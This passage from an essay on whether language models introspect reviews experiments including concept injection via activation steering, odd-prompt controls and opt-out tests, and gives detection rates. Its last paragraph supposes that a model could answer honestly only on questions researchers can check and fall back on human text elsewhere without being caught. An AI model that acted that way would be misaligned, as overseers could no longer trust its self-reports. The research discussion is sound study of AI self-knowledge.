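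The comparison with the classifiers is better evidence. It shows that the models could have succeeded without privileged access, though not that they did. Researchers could use the same method in opt-out tests by training a classifier on the questions and checking how many of the model's declines it predicts. They would need this check even with arbitrary labels, since Li and colleagues' labels were arbitrary too.

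### Injected concepts and odd prompts

Jack Lindsey's 2025 experiments at Anthropic avoid this objection because the clue is not in the input. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their minds. On some trials, he used activation steering to add a vector representing a concept. The models sometimes reported the injection, and they seldom reported one on trials where nothing had been injected.

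This meets the condition of privileged access, but every trial with an injection was also unusual. A model that noticed only that something was odd would have done equally well. Similarly, the monkeys in Hampton's experiment without a sample picture may have declined the test because the trial seemed strange.

Singh and colleagues separated the two explanations by adding trials with an odd prompt and no injection. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi or Zurich, and had to bring it into every conversation. They used open models because they had no access to Claude's activations.

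When Gemma 3 27B could report only an injection or a normal trial, it reported an injection more than four times as often on trials with the odd prompt and no injection (49%) as on trials with an injection (11%). It reported an injection on 0% of normal trials.

The models did badly even when they had a separate option for a manipulated prompt. With one version of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B responded as follows:

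| What the researchers did | "Normal" | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Used an odd prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Singh and colleagues are a little too harsh in counting this as a failure. When Llama reported some kind of manipulation, it described the manipulation as an injection 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after an odd prompt, so it may have had a little information about the difference. But the results varied widely between concepts, and the researchers had chosen the layer and strength of steering that gave the best detection.

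A model could fail this test and still be capable of introspection because, as Singh and colleagues say, a real monitor could detect that its state was unusual without knowing the cause. A model could also pass without a second-order state, because a simple detector might respond to some side effect of steering. Singh and colleagues would give more weight to an internal state that responded to several kinds of abnormality, that other processes used, and that researchers could separate from its usual cue. In an opt-out test, this might be a state of doubt that affected the model's decisions to decline, bet and look things up, and that still predicted errors when the rarity of a name no longer did.

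### What an outsider could find out as cheaply

Song's group tests for introspection by comparing the model with an outsider rather than by looking for a special kind of state. To count as introspecting, a model has to report its own states more reliably than any outsider who uses no more computation. The models in the temperature experiment did no better than other models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, reached the negative conclusion in its title.

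One such comparison would use DeepSeek's confidence to predict GPT-4o's abstentions. It would directly address what models learn from human text, because DeepSeek has learned from much the same text as GPT-4o.

However, Song and colleagues also let the third party question the model itself, which makes their standard much harder to meet. The third party could ask the model a question once and read the probability of its answer. This takes about as much computation as the model's own decision to answer or decline. The decision would then count as introspection only if it revealed more about the model's state than that probability did.

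An outsider who can't see the probabilities would have to ask the question many times to estimate them, which takes much more computation. So the same decision could pass the test if the model's developer hides the probabilities and fail if the developer publishes them. It seems odd for introspection to depend on what a company chooses to publish. The definition makes more sense as a measure of whether a self-report is useful to people outside the model, which is largely what Song and colleagues want it for.

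Singh and colleagues also point out that an observer limited to one conversation can't know Plunkett's random weights, but someone who can collect many of the model's choices can estimate them. So whether a state counts as private depends on the observer.

### Learned skills and learned words

A model that learned to decline during training may still be introspecting when it declines. Training explains where a skill came from, but not what information the skill uses. Hampton's monkeys also had to learn what the symbols on the screen did, and they could still have based their choices on memory.

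Binder and colleagues (2024) give some support to this reply. They trained models to predict their own behaviour, and these models did so better than other models that had the same information. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) cites this as evidence that models can acquire self-knowledge through introspection, not only from training data. Singh and colleagues accept that the result may show privileged access. But a model could succeed by working out what it would say and then identifying the property it was asked about, which requires no representation of its own state.

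Singh and colleagues exclude models trained to introspect from their experiments, because such training may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. That is reasonable if the question is whether ordinary training produces introspection, but special training is not a reason to deny that a model introspects. Rivera and Africa trained a Qwen model to detect steering, and it found 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. Whether it was introspecting depends on what it detects.

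Another reply is that people learn their introspective vocabulary too. A child picks up "I'm not sure" from adults, and nobody thinks this makes all her later reports worthless. The comparison is fair, but an adult may offer the child the phrase when she hesitates, so she hears it while she is in doubt. In pretraining, a model learns the phrase from sentences that express the *writer's* doubt, whatever the model's own state.

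Post-training can connect a model's words to its state by rewarding it for saying "I'm not sure" when its own answers are unreliable. Park and colleagues' training does something similar with "yes" and "no". After such training, the words may be as well connected to the model's state as a monkey's opt-out response is to its memory, but only tests with the controls described here could show whether they are.

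Ignoring reports also loses information, because a decision to answer or decline carries at most one bit. Suppose an experimenter asks a model who composed an opera and in what year. If the model declines, it may be able to name the composer but not the year, and it could say so in a report. The experimenter could ask about each part separately, but only after thinking of the distinction. Choices alone also couldn't show how much Hampton's monkeys remembered about the picture.

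Ethan Perez and Robert Long have proposed keeping self-reports, but first training models on questions about themselves whose answers researchers can check, and then asking about states that nobody can check directly. Opt-out tests could supply some of the checkable questions, such as which test questions the model would have got wrong. But a model might learn to use its internal states for the questions that researchers check and rely on human text for the others. Training would not penalise this, since no one could tell which of the unchecked answers were wrong.
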